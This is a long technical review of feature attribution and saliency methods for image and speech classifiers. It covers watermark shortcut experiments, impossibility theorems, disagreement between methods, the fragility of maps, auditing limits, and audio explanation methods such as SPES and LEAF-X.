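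The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model. Without explanations, the median rating for the shortcut model was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not the team had warned people about possible shortcuts. The maps made people more hesitant but didn't lead them to reject the model.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than people can see. They trained 100 models with a planted shortcut and 100 clean ones on pictures of simple shapes, then trained a classifier to tell from a heat map which kind of model had produced it. On new models, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was added noise, where chance is 50%.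 It was right 84% to 90% of the time on pictures from the shortcut's class that lacked the shortcut. They also criticised SSIM as a measure because, in one of their tests, purely random heat maps scored 0.965 and ideal ones scored 1.

The reply shows that shortcuts leave traces in heat maps. But the classifier was trained on 70 models with each shortcut and 70 without, and building such a training set requires knowing what the shortcut is.

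### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) studied the watermark again in a controlled experiment. They prepared three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, a translucent white watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so ranking the images by the watermark alone would give an AUROC of 0.80. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, on none. They trained convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three.

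| Watermarks in training | AUROC: 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | AUROC: half of each | AUROC: no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks in the first row had learned the shortcut, since their AUROC dropped by 0.133 when the watermark no longer predicted the label. Those in the second row did about equally well on all three test sets.

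The team then made two copies of every test image, one with the watermark and one without, and applied five attribution methods: deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of LRP. They divided the average absolute score in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was typically about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one, however the network had been trained. The next table shows what share of the variation in the ratio each factor explained.

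| Factor | Deconvolution | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark present or absent in the test image | 45% | 64% | 63% | 67% | 54% |
| Trained with an informative or an uninformative watermark | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Trained with an uninformative watermark or with none | 33% | 13% | 13% | 10% | 17% |

The first row pools all three kinds of training. For pairs of these kinds, the figures ranged from 42% to 72%. An edge filter, which uses no network, gave a similar pattern, and the watermark's presence explained 39% of the variation.

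Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mostly reflect salience (how strongly something stands out in the test image) and only slightly reflect what the model has learned. They found further support when they reversed the colour encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures stayed the same and new networks classified them about as well, but with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε the watermark now lowered the ratio instead of raising it.

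A second experiment changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods put a larger share of the attribution on the lightness values when the images were brighter, whether or not brightness had predicted the label in training. The fifth, deconvolution, responded to brightness only in networks trained on images whose brightness predicted the label.

### A feature can matter without predicting the label

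Whether these results count against the maps depends partly on what an attribution should mean. A two-feature example shows why a suppressor, a feature the model uses only to cancel noise, rightly receives a score. Suppose x1 is the signal plus noise, x2 is the noise alone, and the label is the sign of the signal. The best linear model is x1 - x2, which uses the suppressor x2 to remove the noise from x1.

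| Signal | Noise | x1 | x2 | x1 - x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| -1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | -1 |
| 1 | -2 | -1 | -2 | 1 |
| -1 | -2 | -3 | -2 | -1 |

By itself, x2 doesn't help predict the label, because each of its values occurs equally often with both labels. But setting x2 to zero changes the model's output to x1, which has the wrong sign in the second and third rows. In the first row, gradient times input gives scores of 3 and -2, which correctly describe how the model arrived at its output of 1.

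Clark and colleagues count the score for x2 as an error because they want important features to have a statistical association with the label. A map meant to be faithful to the model, however, should give x2 a nonzero score. They are still right that the score could mislead users, since someone who took x2 for a shortcut and removed it would damage a sound model. The watermark on half of each class may work in a similar way, because it brightens part of the animal and a network can learn to subtract it.

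### How far the watermark results go

The AUROC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.898 to 0.871 when half the test images had a watermark, and to 0.847 when most of the watermarks were on dogs. Because the watermarks affected these networks, attribution to them may be faithful, even though watermarks were never informative in training. These networks also gave the watermark more attribution than the other networks did, which is consistent with an unfamiliar pattern disrupting them. Training explained up to 33% of the variation in these comparisons, so the claim that attributions are "largely independent of the actual model" is too strong.

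The comparison between informative and uninformative watermarks is more damaging. One group of networks depended on the watermark to tell dogs from cats and the other didn't, but their ratios were almost the same. This may be partly because the team used absolute values. Two watermark pixels that score 0.3 each add 0.6 to the evidence for "dog", while scores of 0.3 and -0.3 cancel out, but the absolute total is 0.6 in both cases. The study also reports AUROCs for whole test sets instead of how far the watermark moved each image's class score, so we can't check whether the attributions match the watermark's effect.

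The result with reversed colours also has a partial explanation. Gradient SHAP used zero as its baseline, which is black in the normal encoding and white in the reversed one. A white watermark differs greatly from black but hardly at all from white, so its attribution should fall, and that fall isn't evidence that the map ignores the network. The experiments also left out plain gradients and Grad-CAM, the two methods that clearly passed the 2018 tests, and used only fairly small convolutional networks.

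Still, for the five methods tested, a bright patch over a watermark is poor evidence that the model learned a shortcut. The conclusion about the horse photographs still holds because Lapuschkin and colleagues cut out the tag and pasted it elsewhere. Their neural network's map also left the tag unmarked, which would be unexpected if the maps simply highlighted whatever stands out. A user who finds a suspicious mark can run the same test, and can count how often the mark occurs in each class of the training data. In the cat and dog collections, that count would have clearly distinguished rates of 80% and 20% from rates of 50% and 50%, which the heat maps barely did.

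## What can no attribution method guarantee?

The tests described so far expose faults in particular methods. Several mathematical results show that whole families of methods can't answer certain questions about a model, no matter how accurately they compute their scores.

### Two models with the same score

Consider two models with a single input t and a baseline of 0:

f(t) = t

g(t) = 3t up to t = 1/2, and 2 - t after that

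Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at t = 1. A complete method's scores add up to the change in output, and there is only one score here, so it must be 1 for both models. Yet raising t from 1 to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.9. If t were a blood test result and the output a patient's risk, a doctor could learn from the score that this result raised the risk compared with the baseline, but not whether a slightly higher result would raise it further.

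*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that the problem extends to models with many inputs. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet.

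The example extends to larger models by linearity. The difference between g and f is a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at t = 1. Integrated Gradients gives the tent a score of 0 because its value is the same at both ends. Adding the tent to any model, with any number of other inputs, therefore changes none of the scores but lowers the slope in t at t = 1 by 2. Scaling or inverting the tent can produce any slope. The same construction works for SHAP with a bump whose value at the input equals its average over the background sample.

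The theorem shows that such scores can be no better than guessing. If a rule uses the scores to predict whether a model's output goes up or down, its success rate on the least favourable model whose output goes up, plus its success rate on the least favourable model whose output goes down, can't exceed 1. Tossing a coin already achieves 1. This worst-case result means that the scores alone can't rule out the bad case, but it doesn't show that Integrated Gradients and SHAP are wrong half the time on the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the argument to using attributions to find spurious features and to tell people what to change to get a different decision.

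### What the theorem leaves open

The score of 1 correctly measures how much the output changed between the baseline and the input, but it is a mistake to use it to predict what happens next.

If we know more about the model, the score may be enough. In a linear model, dividing the score by the distance from the baseline gives the slope, which is the same everywhere. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that aren't complete. The plain gradient at t = 1 is 1 for f and -1 for g, so it distinguishes the two where the complete methods can't. But the plain gradient is zero for a saturated feature, even if that feature decided the outcome.

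The simplest alternative is to run the model at t = 1.1 and check the output. Bilodeau and colleagues found that once the user has defined the task, repeated runs of the model can do better than many of the more complex attribution methods. But each run tests only one change, and testing many features in combination may take a great many runs. The altered inputs must also be realistic, which is as hard to achieve here as in the masking tests.

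### Why methods disagree

A user who distrusts one method may compute several and look for agreement. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that methods disagreed. Most cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. All but one thought the sizes of the scores weren't comparable between methods.

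The team then measured how closely the methods agreed on photographs. LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked superpixels in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, showed almost no agreement, with a rank correlation of 0.001. The team also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

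According to Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, eight common methods all fit a linear model to the network near the input, but they differ in how they define "near" and how they measure the error of the fit. These differences explain much of the disagreement. To show how much they matter, the table gives the slope that each method finds for the function g at t = 1, assuming that both straight pieces of g continue indefinitely.

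| Method | Where it examines g | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Right next to t = 1 | -1 |
| SmoothGrad, noise with standard deviation 0.5 | Mostly between 0 and 2 | -0.37 |
| SmoothGrad, noise with standard deviation 1 | Mostly between -1 and 3 | 0.23 |
| Integrated Gradients | Evenly from 0 to 1 | 1 |

All four values are correct averages of the slope of g over different regions. Even with SmoothGrad alone, the sign changes when the user changes the noise. For f, every value would be 1, because the slope of f is the same everywhere.

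Han and colleagues turn this into a "no free lunch" theorem. If a linear explanation fits a nonlinear model well in one neighbourhood, it always fits badly in another, so asking for the best explanation makes sense only if you say where it should hold. Consistent with this, Krishna and colleagues found that, on data about criminal defendants, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The theory doesn't cover Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation, so it can't explain why a Grad-CAM map of a radiograph differs from a SHAP map.

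*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead lets developers control how much the methods disagree when they train the model. If training makes the model more like f, the methods will agree for a good reason. But agreement alone is weak evidence. LIME and Kernel SHAP may agree on a photograph partly because both fill the masked superpixels with the same colour, and so share any error that colour causes.

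### Why a husky, and why not a shih-tzu?

Two maps can also differ because they were made to answer questions about different classes. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, sort these questions in two ways. A question can concern one class ("why husky?") or be contrastive, comparing that class with an alternative ("why husky and not shih-tzu?"). It can also concern a narrow class, such as husky, or a broad group, such as dog.

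Suppose the fur in a photograph adds 3 to the class score for "husky" and 3 to the score for "shih-tzu", while the blue eyes add 2 to "husky" and nothing to "shih-tzu". A map for "husky" is brightest on the fur. A contrastive map explains the difference between the two scores, so the fur gets 0 and the eyes get 2. This difference is the right quantity to explain because it determines the ratio of the two probabilities, exp(S_husky - S_shih-tzu). With a linear method such as Integrated Gradients, subtracting one map from the other gives the contrastive map. A doctor choosing between two diagnoses needs the contrastive map, but could easily mistake an ordinary map for one.

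Elisha and colleagues also propose four masking tests, each for a different kind of contrastive or group question. To test explanations for "why husky and not shih-tzu?", they black out the highest-ranked pixels in steps from 10% to 90% and measure how far the probabilities shift from "husky" towards "shih-tzu". With one convolutional network on ImageNet, Iterated Integrated Attributions scored 25.07, Grad-CAM 22.64 and Integrated Gradients 13.48, where higher is better.

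The distinction between the questions is more useful than the ranking of the methods. Three of the four researchers had helped to invent the winning method, which came only third on one of the earlier contrastive tests. They take this as a sign that the earlier test is flawed. It may be flawed, but a test can't be judged by whether it favours the expected winner. Their main tables also include no random ranking for comparison. From the higher scores for broad groups, they conclude that groups are easier to explain than single classes, but the four tests use different formulas, so their scores don't support that comparison.

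### Small changes that redraw a map

Even with the same method and question, a tiny change to the image can change the map. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019) that alterations too small to see can rearrange a map without changing the predicted class. In the same year, Dombrowski and colleagues altered images so that the resulting maps resembled a picture chosen in advance, with almost no effect on the network's output. Someone who wanted to hide a model's reliance on a patient's sex or a hospital tag could use such alterations to produce a harmless-looking map.

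A function with one input shows how this is possible:

r(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01. Its slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which is 11 at x = 0 and about -9 at x = 0.0031. Moving between these two points barely changes the output, but an explanation that treats the slope as evidence switches from strongly positive to strongly negative. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so an attacker can look for such a step in a huge number of directions.

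Both slopes of r are correct where they apply, so the gradient accurately describes an erratic model. Many researchers therefore try to make the model smoother instead of replacing the attribution method. If the gradient changes by at most K for each unit of distance, moving the input by a distance d can change it by at most K × d. For r, K is 10,000. With K = 1, the same step could change the slope by at most 0.0031. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed replacing the sharp bend in each ReLU with a smooth curve, which limits K. But if people use the smoothed network only to compute the map and keep the original for the prediction, the map does not describe the model that makes the prediction.

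Fel examined networks trained so that the output can never change by more than the input does, and linked this property to explanations closer to human reasoning. This is evidence that the explanations are plausible more than that they are faithful to the model. The constraint also limits how steep the function is, but not how suddenly its slope changes. For example, the function |x| satisfies the constraint, but its slope jumps from -1 to 1 at zero.

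### How much one map reveals about a model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what an explanation of one prediction tells us about the rest of the model. They start with all the functions the model could be, given what we already know about it, and keep those that make the observed prediction. They call the explanation informative if keeping only the functions that would also have that explanation makes the set less complex, meaning less able to fit random labels.

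Suppose we know that the model is linear. Many lines pass through the observed prediction, but only one also has the observed gradient. One fixed line can't be adjusted to fit random labels, so the gradient is highly informative. If the model may instead have tiny wiggles like those of r, we can bend almost any candidate function in a minute interval around the input to give it the observed gradient, without changing it at any other data point. The functions with that gradient can therefore fit random labels as well as the full set of candidates could, so the gradient is uninformative.

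By this standard, gradients give no useful information about differentiable functions in general, nor do SHAP values about decision trees in general. Gradients become informative when the function's slopes and curvature are both small, and SHAP values when the trees are shallow. Günther and colleagues conclude that explaining arbitrarily complex models one prediction at a time is bound to fail.

"Uninformative" is a strong word for this. The gradient of g at t = 1 still shows whether a slightly higher t would lower the output, though it gives no information about t = 0.2. The class of all differentiable functions also includes far more irregular ones than training is likely to produce, and the proofs concern tabular data, not images. But given the result, developers who present a map would have to state how smooth the model is or show that the explanation holds throughout a region around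 the input. Günther and colleagues doubt that explanations without such information can satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions.

### Fixing the question first

Many of these problems arise because the word "important" is ambiguous. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Shapley values, LIME, Integrated Gradients, LRP and counterfactual explanations among the methods that assign importance to suppressors. Whether that is an error depends on whether the user is asking about the label or the model.

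A user also has to decide whether to explain one model or every model that would do the job equally well. If two measurements are almost identical, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and another run an equally accurate model that relies on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of all the features can then be both faithful to each model and the same for all of them. The conflict grows as 1/(1 - ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the features. This factor is about 5 at a correlation of 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. Neighbouring pixels and moments of sound are often strongly correlated, and *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025) found low agreement between training runs in most of its tests. The proposed remedy is to average the scores over many models, which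 gives a more stable result but no longer explains the one model that a hospital has installed.

People can often check the answer to a precise question. For example, a hospital might ask whether a different laterality marker would change the diagnosis for a radiograph. It can paste in every marker style it has, run the model each time and count how often the diagnosis changes. If there are too many possible image changes to try, it may be able to compute limits on the model's output that hold for all of them. Fel presents EVA, which uses such calculations, as the first attribution method with formal guarantees.

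Checking is much harder for outsiders who receive only predictions and explanations. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider an auditor who collects many predictions and explanations and looks for contradictions between them. Their bounds show that this can take a very large number of queries when the model has many inputs. To find a contradiction, the auditor needs a second case in the region where the first explanation is supposed to hold. If that region covers a tenth of the range of each of ten independent, evenly spread features, only one case in ten billion falls inside it, so a provider could give made-up explanations for years without being caught.

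## How are predictions about speech and sound explained?

The attribution methods described so far need only an array of numbers, so researchers can apply them to sound with little change. It is harder to divide a recording into parts whose scores a listener can interpret.

### From waveform to spectrogram

Many speech models take in a waveform of 16,000 air pressure values per second, none of which means anything alone. In a tone of 200 cycles per second, the pressure rises and falls once every 80 values, so the scores an explanation gives these values can switch between positive and negative hundreds of times a second even though the tone doesn't change.

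To make a spectrogram, a computer cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and measures the energy at each frequency in each window. In *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) used one-second recordings of 8,000 values. Their windows were 455 values long (57 milliseconds), and each began 35 values after the previous one. Longer windows would have separated nearby frequencies better but blurred the timing. The spectrogram had 227 × 227 cells, or 51,529 in total. Neighbouring columns share over 90% of their data, so two bright cells side by side provide little independent evidence.

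Unlike a photograph, a spectrogram has time on one axis and frequency on the other, so moving a shape sideways changes when a sound occurs, while moving it upwards changes the sound itself. Objects in a photograph hide one another, but sounds add up, so a single cell of a spectrogram can contain energy from both a voice and a fan. Most spectrograms also keep only the energy and discard the phase, which records where each frequency is in its cycle. Without the phase, a computer can't rebuild the waveform exactly, so anyone who wants to play back the highlighted part has to take the phase from the original recording or estimate it.

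### Choosing what to score

Suppose someone says "Turn up the bedroom heat" in two seconds. The number of scores depends on the unit.

| Unit | Typical length | Number in two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform value | 0.06 ms | 32,000 |
| Spectrogram column | 20 ms | 100, each with many frequencies |
| Internal frame | 20 ms | 100 |
| Phoneme | about 80 ms | about 25 |
| Word | varies | 5 |

Internal frames are lists of numbers that the model computes from the audio. The widely used speech model wav2vec 2.0, for example, first condenses the waveform into one list for every 20 milliseconds. Shen and colleagues computed attributions for these lists as well as for the waveform and the spectrogram. Scores for internal frames explain only the layers after them.

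wav2vec 2.0 takes in a waveform, so scoring it on a spectrogram needs an extra step. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) proposes placing an inverse transform in front of the model. This layer turns frequencies back into the original waveform, so the prediction stays the same, but the attribution method can now continue one layer further back and score the frequencies.

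A recording of only two values shows the effect. Let a be their average, which represents the slow part of the signal, and d half their difference, which represents the fast part. The inverse transform is

x_1 = a + d and x_2 = a - d

Suppose the model computes f = x_1 - x_2 and the recording is (3, 1), so f = 2. Gradient times input gives the two waveform values scores of 3 and -1. Written in terms of a and d, the same model is f = 2d, with a = 2 and d = 1, so a gets a score of 0 and d gets a score of 2. Both pairs add up to 2, but only the second shows that the model ignores a, the slow part of the recording.

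*Time series saliency maps* (2025) shows that computing Integrated Gradients directly on the frequencies is equivalent to this procedure for the ordinary Fourier transform, which covers the whole recording at once. But when a spectrogram uses overlapping windows, its cells are not independent. If someone changes one cell, converts the result to sound and computes a new spectrogram, the neighbouring cells will have changed too. A score for one cell therefore describes a change that could not happen alone in any real sound.

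Masking methods also work on frequencies. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) reviews two of them. FreqRISE applies the random masks of RISE to frequencies, but it needs many samples and often gives noisy maps. FLEXtime learns how much of each frequency band to keep, but it applies the same mask to the whole recording, so it can't show when a frequency mattered.

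### Spoken digits and speakers' voices

Becker and colleagues used recordings of 60 people who each said the digits zero to nine 50 times. They trained some networks to recognise the digit and others to recognise the speaker's gender, and explained them with LRP. The two spectrogram networks had different maps for the same recording of a woman saying "zero". The gender network's relevance lay mostly at low frequencies, suggesting that it used the fundamental frequency (heard as pitch) and the harmonics just above it. The patterns in the digit network's map were hard to link to speech sounds.

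To test the idea about gender, the team rescaled the frequency axis so that men's voices had roughly the pitch of women's voices and vice versa. Accuracy fell from about 96% to 20%. A network that was merely confused by strange input would be right about half the time, but this one usually predicted the opposite gender. The test supports the map but doesn't isolate pitch, because rescaling the whole axis also shifts the resonances of the vocal tract, which differ between men and women.

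Becker and colleagues set 1% of the signal to zero in the waveform network for digits and measured its accuracy, which had been 92.5%. Accuracy fell to 92% when they chose the values at random, to 85% when they chose those with the largest amplitude, and to 77% when they chose those with the highest LRP relevance. LRP did find values that mattered, but choosing the loudest values produced nearly half the drop. An audio map should therefore have to outperform a ranking by loudness as well as a random one.

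*XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations for Audio Event Classification* (2023) later used LRP to compare different forms of input for networks that recognise sound events.

### Phonemes

*Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?* (Wu, Bell and Rajan, 2023) adapts LIME to a phoneme recogniser. Phonemes are the speech sounds that distinguish one word from another, such as the first sounds of "so" and "no". The paper uses TIMIT, a collection of recordings in which linguists have marked where each phoneme begins and ends, and explains the recogniser's predictions for one sentence spoken by all 630 speakers.

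A recogniser outputs a sequence of phonemes, while LIME works on a single output. The team therefore silenced random segments of the recording and checked whether each phoneme was still in its place in the transcription. LIME's linear model then used these yes-or-no results to rank the segments. The table shows how often the segment marked by the linguists came near the top of the ranking.

| Method | Ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
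|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, masking anywhere in the recording | 40% | 62% | 67% |
| LIME, masking within a sliding window | 49% | 76% | 83% |
| Sliding window with equal segments of 70 ms | 86% | 96% | 97% |
| Random order of the equal segments | 3% | 12% | 16% |

Wu and colleagues call the version with equal segments the most reliable. They also explain that its test is easier, because nearly 40% of the linguists' segments overlap with more than one of the equal segments, usually two, and a hit on any of them counts. It is unclear how much of the jump from 49% to 86% this explains.

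Even a fair score would measure localisation rather than faithfulness. If the recogniser had inferred a phoneme from its neighbours, a faithful explanation would mark the neighbours and so score lower. The team chose phoneme recognition partly because this problem is worse for whole words, which a recogniser may predict from context.

### One command, from waveform to word scores

Pastor and colleagues computed their word scores for "Turn up the bedroom heat" in four steps:

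1. WhisperX, a speech recogniser that also times each word, transcribes the recording and finds where each word begins and ends.
2. The method discards the pauses, on the assumption that they don't affect the classification.
3. It sets every waveform value within one word to zero, which keeps the recording at its original length.
4. wav2vec 2.0 classifies the altered recording, and the drop in a label's probability is the word's score.

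If "bedroom" lasts half a second, a single score replaces 8,000 waveform values, but the explanation then depends on a second model, WhisperX. It got 1.72% of the words wrong on these commands and 15.77% on a collection of emotional conversations, where more of the scores may be assigned to the wrong word or have the wrong boundaries.

Words also don't convey how something is said, so the team changed the speed, pitch, reverberation and background noise of the whole recording. They averaged the drop in probability over several versions of each change. For the same command, the averages were as follows.

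| Predicted label | Faster | Slower | Lower pitch | Higher pitch | Reverberation | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: increase | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Object: heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Location: bedroom | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

These numbers measure how robust the prediction is and shouldn't be read like word scores. A value of 0.60 for noise, for example, doesn't mean that a quiet room was evidence for "bedroom". The averages also depend on which changes the researchers include. The prediction changed only when the pitch shifted by three semitones or more, so testing only smaller shifts would have given a score near zero.

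Pastor and colleagues tested the word scores by masking. Silencing the highest-ranked words lowered the probability of the predicted action by 0.623 on average, compared with 0.299 for randomly ranked words. A version based on LIME, which silences several words at once, lowered it by 0.638. When they instead kept only the words ranked highest by the LIME version and silenced the rest, the probability fell by 0.05 to 0.17 for the three parts of a command but by 0.26 for emotions, as one would expect if emotion lies partly in the voice and not in particular words. The team acknowledges that these tests use the same kind of masking as the explanations, which favours their method over the random ranking.

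In one study, all 35 participants, who knew some machine learning, preferred the word scores to random scores. They rated the explanations' plausibility at 3.13 out of 4 for English commands and 3.37 for Italian ones.

### Explanations that can be played back

Another way to avoid the spectrogram is to let people hear the explanation. An early example is *Listen to Interpret*, a 2022 paper by Parekh and colleagues. It uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes a spectrogram as a sum of recurring frequency patterns that grow louder and softer over time.

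*Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (2024) presents L-MAC, which trains a second network to produce a mask from the classifier's internal responses. If X is the spectrogram and M the mask, M × X contains the sounds that supposedly led to the prediction and (1 - M) × X contains the rest. Apart from some weights and penalties, training minimises

error on M × X - error on (1 - M) × X

where "error" measures how far the classifier departs from its original prediction. Suppose a recording contains a barking dog and rain, and the classifier predicts "dog". A good mask keeps the bark, so that the classifier still predicts "dog" from the first part and fails to do so from the second. A penalty on the size of the mask stops the network from simply keeping everything.

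The paper reports that L-MAC had better faithfulness scores than the methods it was compared with, and that users preferred it. The faithfulness result is less surprising if the scores come from masking, because the network was trained on almost the same task. A mask can also create evidence, since keeping only a few evenly spaced frequencies of the rain would produce a hum that wasn't audible in the recording. An optional second stage of training makes the explanation easier to understand by making it more like a clean recording, but a cleaner bark may persuade listeners without being any closer to what the classifier used. *Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers* (2024) extends the approach to classifiers that can handle labels they weren't trained on.

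### Recognition and translation, one token at a time

A classifier makes one prediction per recording, but a speech recogniser produces a whole transcript. *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2023) treats the transcript as a single output and looks for a small set of frames that is enough to reproduce it. This requires a rule for when two transcripts count as the same, and the paper tries one based on word errors and another based on similarity as measured by a language model.

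Most current recognisers are autoregressive, which means that they predict each token (a word or part of a word) from both the recording and the tokens they have already written. A model may write "years" after a number with little help from the sound. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024), in *SPES*, therefore compute two maps for each token, one over the spectrogram and one over the earlier text:

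1. Group neighbouring spectrogram cells with similar energy into patches, at three levels of detail.
2. Mask about half of the patches at random and run the model, 20,000 times in all.
3. Separately, blank out random earlier tokens, 2,000 times in all.
4. Measure how much each run changes the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and score each part by the average change over the runs that masked it.

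The masked patches are set to the recording's mean energy. The models were trained on recordings with the same kind of gaps, so this masking should disrupt them less than an unfamiliar fill would.

The change in step 4 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of p log(p/q) over all tokens, where p is a token's probability before masking and q its probability afterwards. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and masking a patch changes them to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The first token's probability hasn't changed, so an ordinary occlusion score for it would be 0, but the divergence is 0.42. The divergence doesn't depend on which token the model chose, so the map shows what affected the decision as a whole but can't show why the model wrote "heat" and not "seat".

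Fucci and colleagues tested the maps by deleting the highest-ranked parts of the spectrogram in steps of 5%. They measured the word error rate for recognition and the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, for translation. If the maps are accurate, the error rate should rise quickly and the BLEU score should fall quickly. The table gives the areas under the resulting curves.

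| Method | Recognition errors (higher is better) | BLEU, German (lower is better) | BLEU, Spanish (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking single cells | 71.39 | 8.79 | 9.03 |
| Bubble Noise, an earlier method | 65.02 | 10.85 | 13.01 |
| SPES | 92.54 | 2.34 | 2.45 |
| SPES with a fixed grid | 90.73 | 2.84 | 2.93 |
| SPES with one token's probability in step 4 | 87.44 | 4.76 | 4.99 |

SPES clearly does best, and measuring the change in all the probabilities contributes more than shaping the patches to the sound. But the comparison doesn't include a ranking by loudness, which did fairly well on the spoken digits. The test also averages the maps of all the tokens in a sentence, so it can't show whether the map for a particular word is right. Scores were higher on average inside a word's time span than outside it, which is better evidence for single words. The maps also fit what phoneticians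 know. They were bright above 4,000 Hz for the hiss in "so" and around 300 Hz for the nasal murmur in "no".

For punctuation and for "years", the spectrogram maps were scattered, and Fucci and colleagues conclude that the models predicted these tokens mainly from the text. The text maps plausibly show that a closing bracket depended on the opening one, and a Spanish question mark on the inverted one that begins the question. However, SPES rescales each map to the same average and spread before comparing the two, so it would hide the difference if masking the text changed the prediction ten times as much as masking the sound. Masking all the sound and then all the earlier text would show more directly which one the prediction depended on.

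### Attention in large speech recognisers

Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, explain much larger models, including OpenAI's recogniser Whisper-large-v3. Their method, LEAF-X, starts from the attention that each output token pays to the frames of sound. A transformer layer has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and LEAF-X gives more influence to heads that concentrate on a few frames. If a head's attention has entropy H over T frames, its influence is

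(1 - H / log T)^(1/τ)

where τ is a setting that controls how strongly the method favours concentrated heads. With four frames and τ = 1, a head that attends to one frame has an influence of 1, a head that divides its attention equally between two frames has 0.5, and a head that attends equally to all four has 0. If the attention weights are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), a plain average gives the first frame 0.58, while LEAF-X gives it 0.83.

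LEAF-X also multiplies the attention by its effect on the token's probability and combines the layers with attention rollout. An optional last step switches off each layer's access to the sound and gives more weight to the layers where this harms the prediction most.

The paper reports that LEAF-X improves faithfulness by 32%, but its margin over the strongest competitor is smaller. On Whisper, LEAF-X scored 0.45 in the deletion test, where lower is better, against 0.72 for LIME and 0.51 for SaCo, another attention method. That is 12% better than SaCo, and the team estimates that scores vary by 0.03 to 0.07 between runs. The percentages are also hard to interpret because the team rescaled every measure, which moves its zero point. SaCo was slightly better at locating words in time (0.73 against 0.72). LEAF-X had the most concentrated maps, but Ranjan and colleagues note that this is partly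 because it favors concentrated heads. They recommend the method as an aid to auditing, not as a guarantee, and they haven't tested it with users.

LEAF-X's maps may point to the wrong part of a recording, because Whisper mixes information between frames before the output tokens attend to them. Attention to a frame at one second may therefore draw on sound from elsewhere. Each token's scores also always add up to 1 across the frames, so a full stop that the model predicted entirely from the text receives as much total attribution to sound as a clearly spoken word. Unlike SPES, LEAF-X has no second map that would show the difference.

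## How reliable are explanations of speech models?

Two training runs of the same speech model can be equally accurate and still have different heat maps for the same recording. To measure how much the maps differ, Shen and colleagues trained wav2vec 2.0 nine times on each task, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. They explained every run with the same method and compared the maps.

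### Nine runs of one model

The tasks were to recognise a speaker's gender, to identify which of 40 people was speaking, and to find the action, object and location in a spoken command. The first two tasks used 12,040 recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' voices. Shen and colleagues kept the model's first layers fixed, so all nine runs received identical internal frames for a given recording. They computed plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and occlusion scores for the waveform, the spectrogram and the internal frames.

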